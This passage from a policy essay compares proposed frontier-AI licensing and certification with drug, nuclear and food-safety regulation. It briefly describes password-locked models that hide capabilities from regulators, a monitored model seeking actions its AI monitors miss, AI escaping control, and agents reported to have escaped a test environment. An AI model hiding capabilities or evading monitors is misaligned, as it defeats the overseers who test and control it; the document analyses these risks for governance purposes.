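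The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes the opposite view of Britain's equivalent institute, recommending that it be independent and technical but not a regulator. A good practical reason for this is that a company may be much more candid with scientists who help it find problems than with officials who can take away its licence. But scientists without legal powers can test only what the company chooses to show them.

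### Regulators that answer to politicians

The licences are part of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer proposal. Its first phase consists of national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase sets up international institutions. Licensing in America alone would not stop companies elsewhere from developing superintelligence, so China also needs a regulator that can refuse licences to its own companies.

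The plan relies on regulators who are politically independent enough to stop training runs, revoke licences and break up companies. China's political system makes that independence unlikely. Its regulators work under Party-led ministries, and much of the enforcement falls to local officials, whose careers depend on economic growth. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. City officials might similarly undermine a safety inspection to protect a prized local AI company.

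ControlAI doesn't answer this objection in its international brief, which calls for independent national regulators. One possible answer is to require competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's nuclear safety regulator is also part of the state, yet it works alongside international inspectors and has a good reputation. Inspectors could probably count chips and check records of training runs under a similar arrangement. They would find it harder to check whether an official had been too lenient in assessing a safety case, because that is a matter of judgement.

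### Certifying a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, opens with the history of approving drugs before sale. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962 it extended this to 180 days and also required trials of whether a drug works.

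The procedure is based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and would cover only the model, not the applications built on it. An invented agency, the Federal AI Administration, would run the process through a board of its own officials and independent experts.

| Approval point | What the developer provides | What the agency can do |
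|---|---|---|
| End of planning | A report of the compute it intends to use | Bring the project into the scheme |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a training timeline, predicted capabilities, safety measures and proof of secure data centres | Refuse to authorise training |
| End of training | The finished model and a plan of tests for an agreed list of safety requirements | Hold the project until the list and the plan are adequate |
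| Before deployment | Test results and an argument for each requirement | Ask for more evidence, refuse, or approve under stated conditions |
| After deployment | Repeated tests and reports of incidents | Fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate |

Before training, the developer must forecast how well the model will perform at various checkpoints (copies saved during the run), with a margin of error for each. If a checkpoint falls outside its margin, the developer must revise the later forecasts and may need tighter security. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through, the board can stop the run. Honest forecasting is in the developer's interest, because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary safeguards and forecasting too low risks a pause.

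While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on a list of safety requirements, called a certification basis. In aviation these requirements are exact. A twin-engined airliner that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent, and emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after a landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. A model's certification basis might include a maximum rate of biased answers on a standard test. A requirement that the model not deceive its users is more important, but nobody can test for that as precisely as they can measure an aircraft's climb.

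After training, the developer carries out the tests. Officials watch some of them, secretly choose others to repeat, and have full access to the model's internals. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests, or ask for permission to use it in a more restricted setting. Internal use by trusted employees is one such setting, so it needs a certificate too, which closes a gap in ControlAI's scheme, at least on paper.

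### Cheating the certifier

The plan grades each obstacle as shallow, blurry or deep. Shallow obstacles have ready solutions, deep ones need much more work before approval can succeed, and there is too little evidence to classify blurry ones as either. Secret training is shallow, because only a few data centres can train a model of this size and their spending is easy to notice. Faked test results and quiet neglect of required safeguards are blurry.

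A developer could deploy an unapproved model by certifying one model and selling another, or by copying a model on the day training ends and letting its engineers use it before the tests begin. It could also hide what a model can do. Researchers have made "password-locked" models, which perform like a weaker model until the user enters a secret phrase. A regulator who didn't know the phrase would test the weaker behaviour and approve the model.

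*Certified Safe* compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The company gave regulators technical-sounding excuses until an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the truth in August 2015. The author therefore wants legal protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps rewards. These would be useful, but the Volkswagen employee spoke up after the cars had been on the road for years, and a dangerous model could do its damage sooner.

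The author's main reason for optimism is that frontier developers need a new approval every year or two, so a company that cheats risks slow and hostile reviews of its next models. Boeing, which agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in connection with fraud in the certification of the 737 MAX, had less to fear because it seldom seeks certification for a new aircraft type. The argument is reasonable for ordinary years, but it fails if a company believes its current model is valuable enough to make the next approval irrelevant. The author concedes that covert use is most tempting when valuable AI seems imminent.

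Other serious obstacles include writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, and avoiding delays that would make the United States lose its lead. It is also unclear how a regulator would find enough qualified staff. The aviation agency's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, whereas only about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates worked in government in 2020. Even so, the author considers approval a particularly promising approach and wants governments to start developing better tests and tracking compute immediately.

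### Why drug approval works

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful about copying it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results, and lists the conditions that make this work for drugs.

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. The company states the drug's intended use on a label, which the regulator reviews, and the public gets the drug through doctors. The company tests the drug on animals, then usually on healthy volunteers, then on patients, and the regulator sees the results at about the same time as the company. Experts know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. An unapproved drug is hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers won't pay for it.

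Large trials let regulators calculate an upper bound on the remaining risk. If each patient independently has a probability p of liver failure, the probability of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

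The same calculation is misleading for a model that refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a row. It works for a good drug trial because the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. But attackers keep rewording a request until something works and then share the wording with others, so their requests do not resemble a random sample of test questions.

Carpenter and Ezell find other ways in which drug-style approval suits AI poorly. As with o3 and its added tools, it is unclear when a customer's changes turn a model into a new product that needs its own approval. Data on one version may be of little use in judging another. A failed drug usually does no harm once it is shelved, whereas an unreleased model is still worth stealing. Companies that deploy models often did not train them, and may lack the information to test them properly.

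The harms are also much less familiar. Carpenter and Ezell warn of the "Lucretius problem", the assumption that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. People who test AI likewise tend to look for disasters they have already imagined.

The drug system is also less strict than its admirers suggest. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no workforce of that size exists to examine AI.

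Some of these gaps could close, and Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI. The FDA began without a veto over ordinary drugs. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove products already on sale, and approval came decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. They suggest that regulators could learn which harms to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports. Compute might make large training runs visible, much as insurance does for drugs, and a few rich developers would be easier to supervise than thousands of small ones.

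Two years later, the most important gap is still the lack of agreed evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that none exist for loss of control or AI that improves itself, or even for capabilities in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the framework, a federal centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies being tested.

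A regulator that learns gradually may act only after people have been harmed. Congress acted in 1938 because a poisoned medicine had killed people in 1937, and a country can recover from that kind of harm. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI may leave no chance to recover, which could justify strict rules before the evidence is good. The regulator would then be refusing permission largely on judgement, and it should tell the developer so instead of presenting the decision as the result of a trial.

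### How a compute threshold wears out

Both licensing schemes use training compute to decide who must apply, and its meaning changes every year. If a result takes C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

With g = 3, the compute needed falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years. If a model needed 10²⁶ FLOP, matching it could take only 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years and 10²⁴ after about four.

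The threefold rate is close to the estimate in *Certified Safe* that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The rate is uncertain, and the tenfold fall would take 3.3 years at twofold a year but only 17 months at fivefold. *Certified Safe* also gives an example of how quickly models shrink. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was the best language model of 2021 on a standard exam-style test. By late 2023, Mistral 7B had beaten it with a fortieth as many parameters.

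Chip performance per dollar also doubles roughly every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold each year. On this basis, *Certified Safe* forecasts that matching the capabilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, which cost more than $150 million then, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also rises. In mid-2024 the best estimates put the largest known model at around 10²⁵ FLOP, and none had passed 10²⁶, so ControlAI's training licence would have applied to a small group. But the compute used in the largest runs was growing more than fourfold a year, or about tenfold in 20 months. The cluster of 25,000 chips from the earlier example reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 12 days. At the 2024 price, such a run costs about $15 million, which many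 companies could afford.

A regulator therefore has reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and a single number can't do both. Raising it keeps the workload manageable and follows the frontier, where unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear first, while lowering it keeps control of a known danger as it becomes cheaper to produce. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which a rule relies on a convenient proxy for what lawmakers care about and the proxy stops working as technology changes.

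*Certified Safe* includes partial remedies. The agency could move the threshold as it learns, or use several thresholds, with a simple report required at the lowest and full certification at the highest. ControlAI's expert board would have similar freedom. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests basing the trigger on facts about the company instead, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. Alder could not escape such a rule by shrinking one training run, and a leading developer would remain covered even as its individual models became cheaper to train.

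A spending test would still miss a small group that copies an old but dangerous capability. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four years, well under ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. A data centre just too small to need a compute licence could do that much computation in six months.

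## Nuclear power: licensing by calculated risk

Anyone who wants to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence, whatever the reactor's size, so nuclear regulators don't have to worry about a threshold becoming outdated. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide who gets a licence.

### From application to running reactor

Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98 per cent of the American nuclear plants now operating were licensed in two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. Its main evidence is a safety analysis report, which describes the design and the site, analyses hypothetical accidents, and explains what would prevent them or limit their effects.

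The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes how the agency licenses a reactor. Staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then compare the design with the regulations and consider factors such as earthquakes, the surrounding population and the company's technical qualifications. An independent group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the commissioners a second opinion. Before the NRC can issue a construction permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts must hold a public hearing, which opponents can ask to join as full parties. For the operating licence, the company submits a final report with the finished design and emergency procedures. This stage includes a hearing only if someone with an interest in the outcome requests it.

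A company could therefore spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, concern about this risk led the NRC to create the combined licence, which has been available since 1989 and covers construction and operation in one decision. The licence lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results required to pass, and the NRC lets the reactor start only after verifying those results. Opponents get another chance at a hearing before the company loads fuel, but they can argue only that the plant fails the agreed criteria.

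A company can also settle some questions in advance. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years without specifying the reactor, and a design certification approves a standard design for 15 years without specifying the location. Later hearings normally can't reopen these questions.

GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions* explains that the licence holds the plant to the configuration in its safety analysis report, so significant changes need an amendment. A first licence lasts up to 40 years and a renewal up to 20 more. Renewal matters because the average American plant is about 42 years old, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026). Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) counts 18 renewals in the year to May 2026.

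The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, discourages them from socialising with plant staff, and lets none of them stay at one plant for more than seven years. In the programme's early years, Congress worried that a resident inspector might lack the technical breadth to oversee a whole plant, or might lose objectivity through daily contact with its staff. The NRC responded to the first worry by saying that the resident is a generalist and that specialist inspectors cover particular subjects.

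### The British alternative

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses site operators and attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence. Many of these require the operator to have "adequate arrangements" for tasks such as training staff or controlling changes to the plant, but leave the operator to work out what those arrangements should be.

The operator must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It submits a safety case that examines the hazards and explains why any further reduction would cost too much for the safety gained. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares four industries with AI, Behrens and Özcan point out that the ONR therefore has to judge each plant individually and that numerical limits matter less in Britain than in the United States or France.

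Suppose an accident would do £1 billion of harm, and a new valve would cut its probability from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000 for the plant's remaining 40 years. On average the valve prevents

0.00005 × 40 × £1 billion = £2 million

of harm. An operator can't refuse to fit the valve just because it costs £3 million, since British law lets it stop only where the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £50 million it could probably refuse.

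This duty is ongoing. If the price of the valve falls, the operator has to reconsider its decision, even though the plant was acceptable last year. An American company that has met the detailed regulations faces more predictable requirements. The British approach also needs regulators with enough engineering expertise to challenge an operator's weak justifications.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

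Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of a system's parts to calculate how often the whole system will fail badly. The analyst starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation such as a loss of grid power. The analyst then lists the safety systems that should respond and traces the outcome of every combination of successes and failures. Some combinations end with damage to the reactor core.

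Suppose an initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and two backup cooling systems each fail once in every 100 demands. The core is damaged only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

But the two systems may share a weakness. A flood can drown both pumps, and a technician who misreads the manual can set both of them up wrongly. Suppose one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables both systems. The probability of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per demand, while the remaining, separate failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008. The frequency of core damage is now

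0.1 × (0.001 + 0.00008) ≈ 10⁻⁴ a year,

ten times the earlier figure, even though neither system has become less reliable.

Adding a third identical system hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would lower the frequency to 10⁻⁷, but if the shared cause disables all three, the frequency stays at about 10⁻⁴. A different kind of backup in a different building would help far more. This is why the reactor design principles in lecture notes by Kadak (2008), a nuclear engineer at MIT, include independence and diversity as well as redundancy.

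A real assessment adds up a very large number of such sequences. It can then calculate how often the containment, the thick building around the reactor, would also fail and release radioactive material.

The failure rates come mostly from records. If pumps of one type have failed to start 20 times in 2,000 tests across many plants, the estimate is 1 in 100. Tests of operators in simulators provide some evidence on human error. For a rare earthquake or flood there may be no useful count, so analysts rely on geological records, models and expert judgement. These inputs can be very wrong. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that its staff had not stated numerical confidence levels when they compared plants with its safety goals.

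Core damage is too rare for its rate to be established by observing reactors. By the 3/n rule used for drug trials, showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or three centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. Calculating the rate avoids this wait, but the result leaves out the risk from any accident sequence that the analyst did not think of. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup generators of several reactors at once.

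### Is the limit one in a million?

The Future of Life Institute cites nuclear power as a precedent for the numerical risk bound it wants at RT2. NRC documents contradict its claim that the United States allows a plant only if government-appointed experts approve a company's study putting the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million.

The safety goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986, concern the people who live near a plant. The plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their existing risk of accidental death, with a similar limit for cancer. If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the plant may add an annual risk of 1 in 2 million per person. Those risks are difficult to calculate, so NRC staff also use simpler figures for the reactor.

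| Yearly frequency per reactor | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | Core damage | Subsidiary objective |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | Large early release of radioactive material | Guideline, used in judging changes to a plant |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | Large release of radioactive material | Suggested in 1986, then abandoned as stricter than the health goals |

The figure for a meltdown is a hundred times looser than the institute's. The policy did include a figure of one in a million, but for a large release, which normally requires the containment to fail as well.

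The institute also treats a goal as a legal limit. An NRC paper repeats the instruction that staff should use the goals "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions". In 2000, according to an NRC transcript, the commissioners rejected their advisory committee's proposal to make the core damage figure a fundamental goal. Behrens and Özcan apply the one-in-a-million figure to the right event, but they too describe it as something operators must demonstrate.

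As the institute says, companies calculate these risks and government experts review the results. But *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that under the older licensing rules the calculation mostly supplements detailed engineering requirements. It is central only in Part 53, an optional set of rules that the NRC completed in March 2026. Under Part 53, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. A legislature that refused AI licences because a calculated risk was too high would therefore be going further than American nuclear law did when the institute cited it.

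### Three Mile Island and the price of a reactor

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Nilsen reports only very minor effects on health in the area. The accident showed that ordinary faults and human mistakes could combine to destroy a reactor.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the government required changes to existing plants and created a separate enforcement office within the NRC. The NRC also listed the safety goals in its plan of action in response. It had already started its resident inspector programme in 1978, although people often assume the programme was a response to the accident.

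No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because the industry also has its own safety group and a strong commercial interest in keeping its plants intact. But an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plant staff had missed.

The slowdown and cost overruns in nuclear construction are easier to document than to explain. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 says that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It blames long reviews and the NRC's hourly fees. The cost of those two reactors, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, more than doubled from an original estimate of $14 billion, according to Beyond Nuclear's *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*. In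 South Carolina, companies abandoned two more units after spending nearly $10 billion. Beyond Nuclear campaigns against nuclear power, but these overruns are not in dispute.

It is much less clear how much of this was due to regulation. Licensing the Vogtle units took nearly four years and building them took more than a decade, so most of the delay came after the NRC had issued the licenses. The South Carolina project also involved corruption findings and a felony conviction. But the NRC now concedes that some of the Vogtle design changes that needed its approval may not have mattered for safety, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Builders have to pay their workers while they wait for approval, even if the change is harmless. Regulation therefore added to the cost, but these cases can't show whether its share was a tenth or a half.

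### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make nuclear power easier to expand. Trump's order went much further, giving the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and setting deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on whether existing ones can keep running.

Officials expect Part 53 to keep reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps to halve the cost of an application (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). In October 2026 the NRC began allowing applicants to reuse test data from reactors sponsored by the Energy Department or the military, though they must still identify any differences in design or site that could affect safety (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). New hearing rules set strict deadlines for the boards that hear objections, on a schedule that is usually 18 months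 for a new reactor and 12 for most amendments and renewals (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Another rule would end the automatic referral of renewals to the advisory committee, and will take effect in February 2027 unless it meets significant opposition (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026).

The largest proposed change is a 553-page rule from July 2026. It would make it harder for the NRC to demand design changes during construction and would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". A companion proposal would delete the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, which closely resembles the British duty, and rely more on fixed limits. NRC officials argue that the existing requirement has led to open-ended demands even when doses are very low.

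Reviews have become faster. The NRC took 14 months to approve construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the reforms, compares this with an older estimate of 36 months and notes that the agency did it with 16 per cent fewer staff than in mid-2024. It also quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that most of the people the GAO consulted had no concern about safety or timeliness.

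FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, which he called unsustainable. The GAO (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations the GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier. Some of these were about having enough knowledgeable staff to review advanced reactors.

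In March 2026 the NRC also voted for changes that, together with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing 25 years of improving performance. Security inspections fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Officials told Nilsen that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, compared the trend with Japan before Fukushima, where years of collusion and self-inspection let safety problems pass.

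A quick review can still be careful, especially if the old reviews wasted time on harmless details. But a mistake in a construction permit may take decades to cause an accident, so a good safety record in 2027 won't show whether the quick reviews were careful enough.

### What carries over to AI

Staged permission is the easiest part of nuclear licensing to copy. An AI regulator could approve a data centre's security once for many training runs, as the NRC approves a site. Permission to train would correspond to the construction permit. The next stage is more instructive because a nuclear company needs permission before it starts the reactor, even if it isn't yet selling electricity. The equivalent for AI is approval before a company uses a model internally.

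AI developers, like power companies, worry about being refused approval after spending a fortune. The combined licence would address this by letting the regulator and developer agree before training which test results would permit release. That is fair to the developer but risky for everyone else, because the tests would be chosen before anyone had seen the model. The NRC can set its criteria early because a certified design is essentially complete before construction begins.

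Resident inspectors would also suit AI. There are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants, so a workforce smaller than the NRC's could cover them, if the government could recruit people with the right skills. An on-site inspector can notice that engineers have switched off an irritating alarm, which no examination of the finished model would reveal. The seven-year limit and the rules about friendships would be just as sensible for AI. But evaluators who work inside an AI company at its own invitation may lack the backing that the NRC's inspectors have from an agency that can punish the company.

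The burden of proof in nuclear licensing also carries over to frontier AI. A power company has to explain why its plant is safe, and it doesn't get a license until it has filled any gaps in the explanation. This is the right default for a developer that doesn't understand its own model. The regulator would still depend on the applicant, since even the NRC bases its review of a design mainly on what the applicant submits.

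### What doesn't

Engineers know that radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel after shutdown, and that the fuel melts if cooling stops for long enough. An analyst can therefore work backwards from a meltdown through every pump, pipe and power supply that cooling depends on. Nobody can do the same for an AI model escaping human control, because nobody has a reliable account of what inside the model would cause it.

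Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the 2,000 pump tests. A new model has no operating record, and its predecessor's is a poor substitute because successive models differ more than pumps of the same type at different plants.

The assumption of independence is even weaker. Suppose a developer uses two AI monitors to watch a third model, and each monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If they failed independently, both would miss only 1 in 10,000. But if the monitors are copies of one model, an action that deceives the first will nearly always deceive the second, so together they still miss close to 1 in 100. In the reactor example, one failure in ten had a shared cause, and here almost all of them do. The monitored model may also look for actions that the monitors miss, a risk that reactor pumps don't pose.

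Nuclear designs change slowly enough for certification to last 15 years. A frontier model can be obsolete before even an accelerated 18-month review is over. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks, probably by reusing most of its earlier findings about the developer's security and procedures and concentrating on what is new in the model.

Nuclear reactors are few and fixed in place. The same is true of the data centres used for the largest training runs, but not of model weights, which can be copied and moved.

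### The case for the comparison

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) defends nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It accepts critics' point that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because they involve central control and clear physical constraints. It instead compares a reactor meltdown with an AI system taking control against its developers' wishes. Both are accidents with a useful technology, and either could do more damage than any company could pay for.

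They admit that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI. But they focus mainly on organisations, where the differences in physics matter less. They cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. An AI company could overlook a worrying test result in the same way, particularly if it uses the model only internally and no outsider is checking. This is the most persuasive part of their case because it doesn't depend on calculating the probability of an AI disaster.

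Kierans and colleagues' proposal on liability is weaker. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, while ensuring that victims get some money quickly. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers for accepting certification. They recognise that a cap does not limit the harm itself. It also reduces what a company would lose through carelessness, so the certification would have to be strict enough to compensate.

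Nuclear history also supports licensing AI before its risk can be calculated reliably. The United States had authorised 133 reactors by 1978, eight years before it had safety goals, and the first full risk assessment of American reactors came out only in 1975. Early regulators relied on engineering judgement and several layers of protection. One of their principles, recorded in Kadak's notes, was that procedures should not make up for weaknesses in the design. But these regulators could require a containment building in case everything else failed. The closest equivalent in AI is an isolated test environment, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs before they attacked Hugging Face.

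## Food safety: hazard controls, inspection and auditors paid by the audited

Most American food factories need no federal licence, so food is a weaker precedent than nuclear power for licensing AI. The Future of Life Institute cites both, claiming that companies in every other sector, even sandwich makers, must give satisfactory evidence that their products are safe before release. American law requires such evidence for a few kinds of food, but it mostly regulates how factories operate rather than the products themselves.

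### Registration, inspection and approval

A factory that makes bread or peanut butter registers with the FDA and renews the registration every two years, but it does not need the agency's approval to register. The factory must also write a food safety plan that lists the hazards in its products and the controls for each. It keeps this plan on site instead of submitting it to the FDA for approval. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires the FDA to inspect high-risk factories at least every three years and others at least every five.

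If food from a factory is likely to cause serious illness or death, the FDA can suspend the factory's registration, and the factory must then stop selling food. The owner can get a hearing within two working days. This power makes registration somewhat like a licence, although the FDA bears the burden of proof.

Slaughterhouses face much stricter control. A slaughterhouse needs a grant of inspection from the Agriculture Department before it can sell meat across state lines, and it can't operate unless inspectors are there to examine the animals and every carcass. Factories that turn meat into ham or sausages get a visit from an inspector at least once a shift. Nobody may sell the meat without the department's mark, so the department can close a plant by withdrawing its inspectors.

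Since 1958, companies have needed FDA approval for new food additives, which requires showing a reasonable certainty that the additive is harmless in its intended use. The law exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe, such as salt and vinegar. For decades companies could decide for themselves that a new substance qualified for this exemption, without telling the FDA. In March 2025 the health secretary told the agency to look for ways to end that practice.

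In the European Union, a company also generally needs authorisation to sell a food that people there did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. EU scientists assess the food's safety first. The EU authorised dried mealworms in 2021. American law has no general approval process for new foods as such.

Some of the boundaries between these degrees of control are strange. The Agriculture Department has long overseen factories that make open meat sandwiches, while the FDA oversees those that make closed ones. A factory that makes closed sandwiches can therefore be inspected every few years instead of daily, although the second slice of bread doesn't change the risk.

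### Hazard control in a bottle of apple juice

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a method of finding the steps in a process where a hazard can be stopped and keeping those steps within fixed limits. The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make food for astronauts. Testing the finished food would have worked poorly because it destroys the samples and usually misses rare contamination. If 1 packet in 1,000 contains salmonella, the probability that a sample of 60 includes no contaminated packets is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94 per cent.

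The FDA requires a HACCP plan for juice. The main hazard in apple juice is a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, which can reach the fruit from manure and survive in the acidic juice. The control step is heating. If N₀ bacteria go into the heater, the number left after t seconds is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D),

where D is the time it takes to kill 90 per cent of them at that temperature. The FDA requires a hundred-thousandfold reduction, so t must be at least 5D. Suppose D is 1.2 seconds at 71 °C. The plant's critical limit is then 71 °C for six seconds. If the pump runs 25 per cent too fast, the juice spends only 4.8 seconds in the heater and ten times as many bacteria survive.

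For monitoring, an instrument records the temperature continuously and a worker checks the pump. A valve makes part of the correction automatically by sending underheated juice back to the heater. Staff hold any juice that got past the valve and find out what went wrong. They also keep a signed record of the temperatures and corrections, so an inspector can check months of the plant's operation in a single visit.

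Juice that meets the standard can still contain some of these bacteria. If the raw juice had 1,000 per litre, the treated juice would have about one per 100 litres. Heating also doesn't prevent later contamination from a dirty bottle, which needs its own control.

### Nobody approves the sandwich

The institute's claim about sandwiches is wrong as a description of American law. A factory making a new chicken sandwich needs a registration, a food safety plan and lawful ingredients, but it doesn't have to send the FDA a sample, a recipe or a study. A café usually needs a permit from a local health department, but the permit covers the kitchen, not each new menu item.

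The claim is partly true, because the sandwich may contain an additive that the FDA has approved, and the meat has probably passed inspection. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) made the more defensible claim that companies must demonstrate compliance with safety standards that agencies such as the FDA enforce. But food companies often demonstrate compliance to an inspector after the food is already on sale.

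The regulation of food additives is a better precedent for licensing new AI models than the regulation of sandwiches, but the exemption for some additives also shows a risk. ControlAI's scheme would automatically approve an application similar to one that already has a licence. If developers could decide for themselves what counts as similar, they would be tempted, as food companies are, to decide in their own favour.

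### Two "superior" factories

Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut butter and paste to other food companies. Its auditor, a private firm called AIB, told Food Engineering that in early 2008 seven of the company's tests were positive for salmonella, but that it shipped the product after retests came back negative. In March AIB gave the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. A second firm gave the plant 91 out of 100 in April.

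A negative retest is weak evidence that a batch is clean, because salmonella is often spread unevenly. If a sample from a contaminated batch tests positive only 30 per cent of the time, a retest has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the batch. An AI developer that reruns a failed safety test until the model passes is likewise mistaken to treat the pass as good evidence of safety.

CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) counted 714 people ill in 46 states. Nine patients died and companies recalled 3,918 products, according to HealthDay's *Peanut Butter Products Linked to Salmonellosis Outbreak*. AIB had also rated the company's Texas plant "superior" in 2008, but investigators later found salmonella there too. In Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009), Representative Bart Stupak blamed the "obvious and inherent conflict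 of interest" of auditors working for the suppliers they judge.

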